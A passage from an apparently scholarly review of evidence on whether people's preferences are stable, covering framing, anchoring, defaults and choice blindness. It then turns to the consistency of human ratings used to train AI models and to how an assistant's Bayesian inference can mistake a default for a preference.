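Mandel's apparently large reduction was not statistically significant, and he had only about 38 people in each group. Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated his procedure with about 98 people per group and found a strong framing effect despite the word "exactly". Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had already been using "exactly" in a yearly classroom version. Over two years and 250 students, 63% chose to save 200 people for certain and 25% chose to let 400 die for certain. The "at least" reading may add to the effect, but it can't be the main cause.

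The wording could also carry information by implying a recommendation. A health official who talks about the 200 people a programme will save sounds as if she is recommending it, and a listener might reasonably take the hint. The word "exactly" doesn't remove that hint. If people are following it, their answers are better evidence of how they take advice than of whether they had a settled view of the risk.

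### A social security number and the price of a keyboard

The wording in the disease problem concerned the decision, but *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) used a number unrelated to it. The researchers showed 55 business students six products with an average retail price of about $70, without giving the prices. For each product, students first said whether they would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then wrote down the most they would pay. The offers were real, and the rules gave students no reason to misstate their maximum.

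Students with higher numbers offered far more. The table shows average offers for four of the products, with students grouped into fifths by their two digits.

| Last two digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Average wine | Rare wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 |
| Second fifth | $11.82 | $26.82 | $14.45 | $22.45 |
| Middle fifth | $13.45 | $29.27 | $12.55 | $18.09 |
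| Fourth fifth | $21.18 | $34.55 | $15.45 | $24.55 |
| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | $27.91 | $37.55 |

In every row, the keyboard is worth more than the trackball and the rare wine more than the average one. More than 95% of individual students agreed with these orderings. They were sure which product was better but had only a very loose idea of what either was worth in dollars. Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness.

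A keyboard has a market price, so a student who doesn't know it might treat any number as a clue to it. To rule this out, the researchers used an unpleasant noise, which nobody buys or sells. They first played 132 people a 30-second scream through headphones, so that everyone knew what they were pricing. They then asked some people whether they would listen again for 10 cents, asked others about 50 cents, and asked the rest no such question. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for hearing the noise for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. Each time, a computer drew a random price. If it was higher than the person's own price, they heard the noise and received the computer's price; otherwise they heard nothing and received nothing. People could not gain by exaggerating, because their own price decided only whether the deal happened.

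People who had seen 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average to listen to the noise, while those who had seen 10 cents asked for about 40. Both groups asked for more when the noise was longer. They went through nine rounds, listening to the noise again whenever a deal went through, and the gap between the two groups did not close.

The students' first prices shaped their later ones. In a version with longer noises, 90 students priced noises of 100, 300 and 600 seconds, in rising or falling order. Students who started with the 100-second noise wanted $5.56 for the 300-second one, because it was worse than what they had just priced, while those who started with the 600-second noise wanted $3.65, because it was better. Each student's prices made sense as a series, but the first group wanted about 50% more than the second for the same noise.

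Another experiment tested whether people treat anchors as information. Forty-four students heard three different noises, and before pricing each one they considered a payment of 10, 50 or 90 cents. Half saw these amounts in rising order and half in falling order. By the third noise, both groups had seen all three amounts, so if they had treated them as information, they should have asked for about the same price. But the first amount still affected their prices more than the latest one. Students who had started with 90 cents and just seen 10 asked for 63 cents, while those who had started with 10 and just seen 90 asked for 45.

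Markets did not correct the effect either. When groups of six to eight students bid against one another to hear the noise, the bids within each group moved closer together, but towards a level that depended on the group's anchor. The average payment per noise was 59 cents in groups that had seen a dollar and 8 cents in groups that had seen 10 cents. Everyone in a group had seen the same anchor, so other people's bids were less useful as information than they would normally be.

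It's less clear whether anchors change how much people dislike an experience. After the pricing rounds with longer noises, students ranked the noise against ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds or discovering they had bought spoiled milk. The anchor had no detectable effect on this ranking, which suggests that it instead changed how students turned dislike into dollars. But in a further experiment, anchors also affected how people traded one unpleasant experience for another, so the conversion into money may not be the whole explanation.

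### Repeating the anchoring experiments

In 2021 a journal retracted a paper on honesty that Ariely had co-written, because it contained fabricated data. He denied fabricating the data. The anchoring results don't depend on that paper, but the retraction makes independent replications of them more important.

Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the first noise experiment with 116 students in Bologna. Those who saw 50 cents asked for an average of 25.2 cents, and those who saw 10 cents asked for 19.6. The difference was 29%, compared with about 50% in the original, and was not statistically significant. Like Ariely and colleagues, the researchers counted any price above a dollar as 101 cents. Without that adjustment, the two averages were practically identical.

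Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2013) object that this experiment could not distinguish a weak effect from a fairly strong one. Nearly half of the prices in Bologna were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low anchor to pull them down. Someone whose price would have risen from 3 to 6 cents might also have rounded both figures to 5. The length of the noise had a smaller effect in Bologna too, and the anchor's effect was about as large relative to it as in the original study. Maniadis and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from their experiment alone. They recommend several independent replications of any surprising result, and a few now exist for consumer products.

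Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, reviewed earlier anchoring experiments and ran their own. Bergman and colleagues had found an anchoring effect for five of six products with 116 Swedish students, while Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis had found none for any of six products with 78 American students. Yoon and colleagues suspected that procedure explained the difference, since the American students had used computer-generated numbers and had come to a laboratory instead of a classroom. They varied both features and found anchoring in every condition. They also found it when students drew a new number for each product, and when students first recalled what they had paid for similar things.

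Yoon and colleagues pooled five studies and found an average correlation of 0.27 between the anchor and the amount people would pay. Each extra dollar on the anchor raised the offer by about 23 cents. By that estimate, raising the anchor from $10 to $90 would add about $18 to an offer. In the original keyboard data, offers rose by almost $40 over a similar range.

Results vary between studies partly because some anchors are more plausible as prices than others. In one of Yoon and colleagues' experiments, 91% of students valued a box of chocolates at $25 or less. To most of them, $40 and $80 are both absurd prices, so considering one rather than the other hardly changes their offers. For a Bluetooth keyboard, most offers fell between $25 and $75, so the same anchors could shift offers more. This fits the idea that people have a range of acceptable prices and that an anchor mainly influences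 where in that range they settle. But the plausibility of the anchors explains only a small part of Fudenberg and colleagues' null result.

Much larger reviews exist, but they mix prices with factual estimates. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, found an average effect of 0.825 on a scale close to Cohen's d, which remains large after correction for publication bias. That average is too high to apply to prices. When Klein and colleagues gave people anchors for questions such as the height of Mount Everest, the effects ranged from 1.17 to 2.42, several times what studies of prices usually find. A person estimating a mountain's height is looking for a correct answer and may take any number as a hint.

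The same meta-analysis found weaker or absent effects when the anchor was a random number. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, also found weaker effects when the anchor was less informative. At least one large experiment with an openly random price for a bottle of wine found no effect. So some of what looks like arbitrary influence is probably people drawing a reasonable inference from a number they think means something. The meta-analysis also found smaller effects in studies that paid people for their answers, but the preregistered experiment varied incentives directly and found that they made little difference. The experiment is better evidence on incentives because studies with and without payment also differ in other ways.

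### Why orderly answers do not prove a prior preference

Ariely and colleagues use an imaginary wine buyer to show how a consistent set of prices can come from an arbitrary start. She would accept any price between $5 and $30 for an average bottle, and any price between $10 and $50 for a rare one. Someone asks if she would buy the average bottle for $25. Her preferences don't settle the question, but she has to answer, and she says yes. To be consistent, she then has to accept the rare bottle at $25 too. If she names her maximum for each, both figures will be at least $25, and the rare wine's will be higher. If she had said no, she would have ended up with lower prices that were just as consistent.

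Consistent choices don't prove that a person has a real preference, although economists usually treat consistency as the sign of one. A person who remembers her earlier choices and tries not to contradict them will pass any test of transitivity, whatever determined the first choice. The fact that people buy less when prices rise is also weak evidence. Gary Becker pointed out in 1962 that shoppers who picked at random from everything they could afford would do the same on average.

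The prices from the first noise experiment roughly follow a simple formula:

price = k × g(length of the noise)

Here g describes how the price grows with the length of the noise, and k sets the overall level. The ratios between a person's prices for different lengths were about the same whichever anchor she had seen, so the anchor affected k but not g. A program that recorded one student's prices could fit this formula well and predict what she would ask for a 45-second noise. But her prices alone would not show that k came from a number on a screen. To find that out, the program would need to compare them with the prices of students who had seen other anchors.

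The formula is only approximate. In the experiment with rising and falling orders, students who began with the shortest noise priced the longest at 1.9 times as much as the shortest, while those who began with the longest priced it at 2.6 times as much. The order therefore affected the ratios too, though everyone still wanted more money for a longer noise.

The students still had preferences. They almost certainly disliked a minute of screaming more than ten seconds of it before anyone asked, but they had no price in mind for avoiding it. The order of someone's answers is often more reliable than the amounts, but an assistant needs the amounts to trade one thing off against another. If it starts by asking a first-time buyer whether she would spend $200 on hiking boots, her later answers may be consistent with one another mainly because that question influenced them all.

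### Extra options and defaults

Adding an option that almost nobody wants can make an existing option more popular. This would not happen if everyone had a settled ranking, because a new option could then only take choices away from the others. In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Tversky offered people either $6 or an elegant pen, and 36% took the pen. When another group could also choose a second, less attractive pen, only 2% took it, but 46% took the elegant one. The unattractive pen served as a decoy, making the elegant pen look better by comparison. Adding an extreme option can have a similar effect. People split evenly between a cheap camera and a mid-priced one, but when the researchers added a much more expensive model, 57% chose the mid-priced camera and only 22% the cheap one.

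Later attempts to produce the decoy effect have often failed. In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found it mainly when numbers described the options, such as a price and a quality score, and rarely when people saw pictures or tried the products. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported that year that only 11 of their 91 attempts had reliably produced the effect. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto, who had first described the effect in 1982, replied that it should not appear when people already have strong preferences or don't notice that the decoy is worse. Their objection is reasonable, but it limits the effect to a fairly narrow set of decisions.

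A default is what someone gets if she does nothing. In 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. Of those who had to opt in, 42% agreed to donate, and of those who had to opt out, 82% remained donors. A third group had no default and had to choose, and 79% of them agreed. This is close to the opt-out figure, so the opt-out default may have changed little, while the opt-in default may have kept people who were already inclined to donate from agreeing.

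People may keep a default because changing it takes effort, because they see it as a recommendation, or because they have come to regard it as something they already have and would be giving up. Only the third reason clearly involves a change in how much they want the options, and people who never open the form where they could change the default have not expressed a preference.

Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 studies of defaults in 2019 and found an average effect (Cohen's d) of 0.68, with wide variation between studies. Journals publish successful experiments more readily than failures, which can inflate such averages. In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues found an average effect of 0.43 for nudges, a broader group of interventions that includes defaults. Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data, corrected for publication bias, and found almost no average effect.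 For the category that includes defaults, the evidence was too weak to determine whether there was an effect.

Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided much of the publication bias by obtaining the complete records of two American nudge units, which run trials for government agencies. The average nudge in these trials raised the share of people doing what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. This is strong evidence that published studies exaggerate the effects of nudges in general. The evidence is weaker for defaults, because the units rarely tested them.

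### After the choice

People can lose track of what they chose. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women and asked them to pick the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at once, and about a quarter if we count everyone who claimed afterwards to have suspected something. Some explained their choice by mentioning earrings that only the rejected woman was wearing.

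In studies of choice blindness, some people who choose one of two photographed faces and are then handed the other don't notice the swap, and explain why they chose it. This shows that people can give reasons for a choice they never made, so we should be cautious about treating explanations as evidence of preferences. By itself, it doesn't show that they came to prefer the other face, so the same research group tested that in 2014 by having people choose between the faces again. Those who had accepted a swapped photograph were more likely to pick the face they had originally turned down. However, the faces were often similar, and a person with a strong preference would presumably notice the swap.

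Psychologists had believed since the 1950s that choosing changes preferences even without trickery. In 1956 Jack Brehm asked women to rate household appliances, let them choose one of two to take home, and had them rate the appliances again. The second time, they rated the chosen appliance higher and the rejected one lower. Dozens of later experiments used the same procedure.

In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that this experimental design can produce the same result even when nobody's preferences change. Suppose a woman's liking for a toaster is 6 out of 8 and her liking for a lamp is 4, but each rating can come out a point too high or too low. She first rates both at 5, so the experimenter treats them as tied and asks her to choose one. She takes the toaster because she likes it more, and her choice reveals a preference that the first ratings missed. When she rates them again, the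 errors are as likely to go one way as the other, so on average the toaster gets 6 and the lamp 4. The gap between her ratings has grown from zero to two points, although she likes each item exactly as much as before.

One remedy is to have a control group rate everything twice before choosing. Choosing cannot have caused any change between those two ratings, so researchers can subtract that change from the one in the main group. Tali Sharot and colleagues instead told people that two holiday destinations would flash on a screen too quickly to see, and asked them to pick one. The screen actually showed nonsense, so the choice could not reflect any existing preference. People's ratings of the destination they believed they had chosen still rose afterwards.

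In 2021, Hadar Enisman and colleagues pooled 43 studies with designs of this kind and found an average effect of 0.40. So choosing changes preferences, though by less than the early experiments implied. The job-offer experiments by Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak also avoid much of the problem, because a randomly assigned fact about each job's location determined most of the students' choices.

### How the four influences compare

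The effect of wording has been the most consistent across countries and laboratories, and at 0.60 it is also large. The main reservation is that most of this evidence comes from a single, rather strange problem about 600 lives, and Gaines's result shows that small changes to the text can matter.

For consumer products, anchors have almost as large an effect as wording, with a pooled correlation equivalent to a Cohen's d of roughly 0.56. The effect of anchors is less dependable, because individual studies have found anything from no effect to very large ones and nobody has fully explained why. Field experiments in which customers spent their own money have also found weak effects or none.

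Changes after the choice are smaller, at about 0.40, and the evidence for them is more recent because researchers had to discard most of the early experiments. People's failure to notice a swapped photograph is striking, but there is much less evidence on how long the resulting preference lasts.

The effects of option sets and defaults are the hardest to assess. Of the effects covered in this section, the evidence is weakest for decoys. Defaults may well have the largest effects, particularly when people would otherwise not bother to decide, but the published average effect size of 0.68 is probably too high, and no one knows by how much. Even a very large default effect can come from people who never formed a preference.

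## How stable elicited preferences are

Wording, anchors and extra options can all change people's answers, but people may still have lasting preferences that such experiments miss. Itamar Simonson, who had shown with Tversky that an unattractive pen makes an elegant one more popular, came to think that researchers had read too much into results like his own. In *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, Simonson (2007) agrees that people often construct preferences, but he thinks much of the evidence mainly shows how hard people find it to judge a feature on its own or trade it off against another. They use whatever comparison is available instead, such as which option is in the middle. He adds that some of the best-known demonstrations used rather unusual tasks and still led to sweeping conclusions.

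### Inherent and discovered preferences

Simonson argues that people also have inherent preferences, which don't depend on the context of a choice. Someone may be receptive to certain features or combinations of features, including ones that don't exist yet. These preferences matter most when the person experiences the product. Suppose a shopper picks a medium pillow because it seems a safe compromise between a soft one and a firm one. The other two pillows influenced her choice, but whether she likes sleeping on the medium one will depend more on her inherent preferences.

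A preference that appears only afterwards is hard to test for, and experience does not always remove the influence of context. In the noise experiments by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, the anchor still affected people's prices after nine rounds, but not how they ranked the noise against other annoyances. This fits a compromise view that people's dislike of the noise was inherent but they constructed the price.

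James Bettman, Mary Frances Luce and John Payne replied to Simonson in 2008 that constructed preferences can be stable. Someone can work out her answer afresh each time and still reach the same one if she draws on the same memories and weighs them in the same way.

The economist Charles Plott, who had tried with Grether to eliminate preference reversals, proposed the discovered preference hypothesis in 1996. He held that people have consistent preferences but need practice, incentives and feedback to find out what they are. He thought people's first choices are impulsive and partly random, and that their later choices become more consistent as they learn the consequences.

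If Plott is right, people should end up with the same preferences wherever an experimenter starts them. If practice instead helps people construct their preferences, the starting point may have a lasting effect. The noise auctions support the second view, because each group's bids converged on a level that depended on its anchor. But the auctions tested only one unfamiliar product in a short session, and Plott could reply that the bidders needed more varied feedback.

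### How practice makes preferences more consistent

Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, take the middle position that people construct preferences when a kind of product is new to them and develop stable ones with experience. To find out which experiences make preferences stable, they had 84 students earn points by listening to unpleasant sounds that varied in loudness and length. One group began by reading descriptions of the sounds, and another began by reading the descriptions and hearing the sounds. A third group began with easy choices, in which one option offered the same sound as the other for fewer points. The last group began with hard choices, in which they had to trade off noise against points.

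Everyone then made 45 choices among ten new sounds, listening to each sound they chose. Afterward, they divided 100 points among the ten sounds to show how much they liked each. A choice counted as a violation if the student later gave more points to the sound they had turned down. In the group that had heard sounds without choosing between them, violations fell from 35% of the first nine choices to 21% of the last nine. Violations also fell in every other group except the one that had started with hard choices.

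Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that hard choices stabilise preferences fastest, and that students who started with them therefore had less left to learn. The evidence is indirect, because the total number of violations did not differ significantly between these students and those who started with easy choices. The groups differed more clearly in confidence, with students who had practised on easy choices feeling surer of their later choices, although they were no more consistent.

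In another experiment, 39 students chose a microwave oven from each of 12 sets of three, and then rated all the ovens. They chose an oven other than the one they later rated highest in the set 60% of the time in the first half and 49% in the second. Choosing at random would produce this inconsistency about two-thirds of the time. So even with practice, the students were closer to choosing at random than to perfect consistency.

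The improvement may also overstate how far the students' preferences settled. The later choices came closer in time to the final ratings, so they would have matched those ratings better even if the students' preferences had kept changing at a constant rate. But that would not explain why the students also chose faster as they went on and became more certain of how much price, capacity and power should count.

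Practice can also lead people away from their first preferences. Hoeffler and Ariely give the example of drinkers who start with light, sweet beers and come to prefer bitter ones. Such a drinker comes to want more bitterness, rather than becoming more precise about how much she wants. This is a preference change if her earlier taste was settled.

### Choosing between kidney patients

Researchers can measure stability more directly by asking people the same question on different days. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including number of dependent children, years of life they stood to gain, time on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Participants made 60 choices in each session, with up to three days between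 sessions. The main results cover 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed three to five sessions.

Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the positions of the patients to make people less likely to remember their earlier answers. They then calculated how often each person gave an answer other than their most common one. On average, this happened 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison.

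Those figures make people's preferences look more stable than they are. A person who gives one answer eight times and the other twice scores 20%, but two of her ten answers picked at random will differ 36% of the time. Someone who flipped a coin for every answer would score only about 34% to 38% on average, because whichever answer came up more often would count as her usual one.

Answers were most stable in the two easiest comparisons, where seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other. They were less stable when the advantages were evenly divided. They were also less stable among people who considered more features. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changes are not just random noise. The effect of difficulty does not show this, because the Boltzmann formula used in inverse reinforcement learning also predicts that a person with a fixed reward function will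 switch most often between options she values almost equally.

Their other evidence comes from fitting a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session and comparing the models' predictions on 10,000 new pairs of patients. The longer the time between two sessions, the less a person's two models agreed. Noise alone could make two models disagree, but it would not make them disagree more after a longer gap. However, the relationship was weak, with a correlation of −0.12.

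The researchers split the participants at the median on both measures to see how people's decisions were changing:

| Repeated answers | Fitted models | People | How they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few features, and fewer as the sessions went on |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Began with more features, then also narrowed down |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features in much the same way |
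| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features and kept changing their importance |

The changes in importance are harder to interpret than they seem because the researchers measured them by adding up the differences from each session to the next. That total could only grow, and estimation error would have made it grow even if nobody's priorities had changed.

Better evidence of change comes from predicting people's later answers. In the group that was unstable on both measures, a model trained on one session usually made more errors the more questions the person had answered since that session. The pattern was clear for three of the four training sessions. Constant noise would produce a constant error rate, so something about these people's decisions was probably changing, though that could have been fatigue.

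People with unstable preferences were also harder to predict in general. One kind of model, trained on each person's own answers, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both.

Even if an assistant detected such a change, it would be unclear whether the assistant should follow it. Someone who ends up considering only the years of life a transplant would add may have worked out what matters to her, or she may be tired of reading about eight features. Keswani and colleagues think researchers can't tell which from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons. The real rate of instability may be higher than they found, because about two-thirds of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks did not complete three sessions, and those who did were probably more conscientious than average.

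### Asking again about AI outputs

Raters for RLHF datasets rarely judge the same output twice, so there is less evidence about how stable the judgments used to train chatbots are. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest. Participants compared pairs of replies to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One reply in each pair drew on stored information about them and the other did not. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 of these comparisons without seeing their earlier answers.

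When people compared the same replies a second time, they preferred the same one in 68% of cases. They did so in 74% of cases where they had originally called one reply "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". This difference could easily be due to chance in such a small sample, but the researchers were concerned enough to train and test their reward model only on the "much better" judgments. Some of the changes were probably mild, because people could also say the second time that the replies were about the same.

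People's general preferences about how AI should behave seem to last much longer. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to write a short description of how an AI should behave, then chat with several models and rate their replies. About two years later, 530 of them returned for *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The share who used language models every day had risen from 5% to 32%, yet 92% agreed that their old description still reflected their preferences. Slightly under half chose to edit it, and most of the edits were small.

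Showing people their own words and asking whether they still agree is a lenient test. In the experiments with swapped photographs, some people defended choices they had never made. The descriptions were also fairly general, and a person can consistently want an AI to be honest and helpful without having a settled view of which reply is better.

The returning participants' judgments of particular conversations were less consistent. They talked to four models side by side, rated each from 0 to 100 and ranked all four. Although they rated and ranked the same conversations within minutes, the model with the highest rating also ranked first in 69% of trials, compared with 25% expected by chance. Their behaviour was a worse guide to their preferences, since the model they spoke to first or wrote to most was their stated favourite only about 30% to 39% of the time.

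Still, the average order of the four models was the same whether the researchers used ratings, rankings or the amounts people said they would pay. A developer who wants to know which model is more popular can therefore get a reliable answer from people who often contradict themselves. An assistant trying to learn one person's preferences can't rely on this averaging.

People may be more consistent when they judge what a text is like than when they judge how good it is. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI replies were in meaning, and later saw some of the pairs again in reverse order. They gave the same score out of 5 in 19 of 24 cases. For overall similarity, which leaves more room for interpretation, they gave the same score in 16 of 24.

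### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in people's ratings in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people had rated replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". In *PluriHarms* (2026), Americans had rated how harmful it would be to answer different prompts. The researchers used software to find pairs of similar prompts and counted a pair as inconsistent if the same person's two scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. By this measure, 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent. They put the median rater's rate at 56% in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

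These rates are probably too high, because similar prompts do not always deserve similar scores. PRISM showed people up to four replies to their opening prompt to find out which ones they liked better. Of its 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical replies. In PluriHarms, about two-thirds of the inconsistent pairs came from prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues judged to differ in harm.

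A stricter test kept only cases in which a person had rated the same reply from the same model to the same prompt. This left 44 cases, with an average difference of 35 points. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted them into four types:

| Type | What they think the scores reflect | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
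| Constructed preference | A judgment formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion or carelessness | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the user's question, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference | A real view that has not fully formed | 1 | A reply agreeing that people who lead insurrections are not good people, scored 63 and 85 |

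They recommend discarding non-attitudes and fixing the procedure that produces artefacts. They would keep constructed preferences but interpret them with caution.

The table doesn't show how common each type is among ratings in general, because the researchers selected these 44 cases for being inconsistent. They also assigned the types themselves, partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They decided that nobody could have one about a greeting, so they classified all 18 cases with generic content as non-attitudes. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

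Some of the 44 cases may simply be two copies of the same reply shown on one screen. After the opening turn in PRISM, the program showed people two replies from the same model to each message, and the two could be identical when someone wrote a simple thank-you. A person who scored one copy with care and moved the slider almost anywhere for the other would look as if she had no stable attitude.

### The framing test and the changed verdicts

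In the PluriHarms data, Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of differently worded prompts that they considered equivalent. The same person's scores for the two prompts in a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave a score of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise its power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

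| Prompt pair | Average harm score, first version | Average harm score, second version | Scores more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Reverse-engineering an app for security research | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Manipulating a nuclear reactor | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

If wording pushed everyone in the same direction, the averages would differ. They clearly differ only for the two reactor requests, which may not be equivalent, since maximising power output sounds more like a legitimate goal. For the security question, many people changed their scores a lot, but the changes cancelled out. Different people could have reacted to the wording in opposite ways, or they could have changed their scores even if the wording had stayed the same. Nobody rated an identical prompt twice, so we can't separate these explanations.

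Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out the more inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. To get such verdicts, they repeatedly drew five raters at random and took the majority view, counting scores above 50 as harmful. Without repeated items, they had to measure a person's inconsistency indirectly:

inconsistency ratio = variance of her scores within a theme ÷ average variance of random sets of her scores

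A theme is a type of harm, such as self-harm or privacy. A rater who gives every prompt in a theme about the same score has a low ratio. But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in severity. A rater who gives a mild prompt about animal cruelty 30 and a graphic one 95 may just be reading more carefully than a rater who gives both 100, yet she will tend to have a higher ratio.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters with low ratios gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than raters with high ratios. They treat this as evidence of bias and take it to mean that unstable judgments are more permissive. Another possibility is that strict raters condemn everything in a harmful theme, which the formula counts as consistency.

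The 18.6% figure is uncertain. In the researchers' appendix, 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts changed verdict when only the more consistent half of raters voted, and 11 did when only the less consistent half voted. The first count is about 11% of the prompts, and the published figure seems to be both counts added together. Some verdicts would also change if the researchers dropped half the raters at random, especially on prompts that divide opinion, but they don't report how many. They also did not retrain a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they say it remains open whether filtering would improve one.

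### Inattention and random noise

Some of these contradictions surely come from inattention. Ghafouri and colleagues counter that the inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks, but someone can pass every check and still occasionally misread a reply. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators labelled how pairs of sentences were logically related, explained their labels and later reviewed them. They identified their own errors in 188 of 500 items. Each item had four annotators, so the error rate for any one of them was lower, but careful people clearly make mistakes that they can recognise on review.

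But inattention doesn't explain all of the instability. In the kidney study, people who took longer over the repeated comparisons tended to be less stable, the opposite of what we would expect if rushing were the cause. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read pairs of AI replies before choosing one. Annotators who went back and forth between the two replies at least twice were more likely to disagree with one another, while those who reread a reply were more likely to agree. Going back and forth looks more like indecision than carelessness, but the study measured disagreement between people, not whether one person would change her mind.

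Random noise is a stronger rival explanation for unstable answers, and political scientists have argued about it for decades. In 1964 Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost random answers when interviewers repeated the same political questions, and concluded that they had no real opinions. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that vague questions caused most of the instability. In 2008 Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder found that people's views look much more stable when researchers average their answers to many questions on the same issue. A single rating of an AI reply may likewise be a poor measure of a fairly stable attitude.

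Ghafouri and colleagues think that if a rater chooses reply A over reply B in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to treat her as having a weak preference for A and to train on it. They object to using the same noise model for someone who has no preference or whose answers depend on the wording. Averaging more ratings would reduce random errors, but if every rater sees the same misleading wording, the average would still be biased.

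Noise around a fixed preference also can't account for all the behavioural evidence. It failed to reproduce the pattern of reversals in Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, and it doesn't explain why models of people's kidney decisions get worse with time. The question is more open for RLHF ratings, because researchers have rarely separated noise from construction by repeating some items in the same wording and others in a different wording. If people contradicted themselves equally often in both cases, noise would be the better explanation.

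### Which preferences are likely to be stable

Preferences are most likely to be stable when one option is better in nearly every respect, as in the easiest kidney comparisons. A rater who reads a reply should also be fairly consistent about whether it answers the question or just repeats it. People probably have stable preferences about products they have used and whose trade-offs they have faced several times. Their broad principles for how an AI should behave also seem to last, but these often don't settle which of two decent replies is better.

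Preferences are less likely to be stable when strong considerations favour each side, or when two replies are nearly equally good. This is often true of judgments about political neutrality and emotional support, because a rater can reasonably see the same cautious reply as balanced one day and evasive the next. Exact amounts, such as prices for an unfamiliar experience or points on a 100-point scale, may also be unstable. Someone can reliably find a greeting acceptable without knowing whether it deserves 60 or 90, so Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking only whether such replies are acceptable.

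Many tasks will fall somewhere in between, and developers can test those cheaply by repeating some items. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 rating project would add $250. They advise putting at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, so that raters are less likely to remember their first answer.

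## Inferring goals from choices that depend on the frame

An AI system that learns from people's choices has to turn each choice into a new estimate of what they want. It usually does this with Bayes' rule:

P(goal given choice) ∝ P(goal) × P(choice given goal)

The probability of a goal after a choice is proportional to its probability before the choice multiplied by the likelihood, which is the probability that someone with that goal would choose that way. Most systems calculate the likelihood with the Boltzmann formula, which gives better options a higher probability but does not account for the default, the order of the list or the wording.

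### A worked example with a default

Suppose a woman orders groceries through an AI assistant, which offers her two brands of tinned tomatoes every week. She has no preference between them. The assistant preselects brand A, and she leaves it selected 80% of the time. This figure is only illustrative, since real defaults vary a lot in strength. The assistant ignores the default when it interprets her choices. It assumes that, 80% of the time, people choose the brand they prefer, and it starts by treating each brand as equally likely to be the one she prefers.

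When she takes A, the odds that she prefers A become 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1. Each further choice of A multiplies the odds by four, so after three choices in total they are 64 to 1, and the assistant puts the probability that she prefers A at 98.5%. If it had preselected B and she had taken the default three times, it would have put the same probability on her preferring B.

More data makes the error worse. Over ten weeks she chooses A eight times on average, which puts the odds at about 4,000 to 1. Checking the assistant's predictions wouldn't expose the mistake either, because it correctly predicts that she will choose A 80% of the time.

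The assistant can avoid this by including the default in the likelihood. If it assumes that people take the preselected brand 80% of the time whichever brand they prefer, then choosing A is equally likely under both hypotheses, and its estimate stays at 50% however many choices it observes. But this assistant would also learn nothing from the choices of a customer who does have a favourite.

De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, use a choice rule that could represent both influences:

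P(person chooses an option) ∝ pull of the option × exp(β × value of the option)

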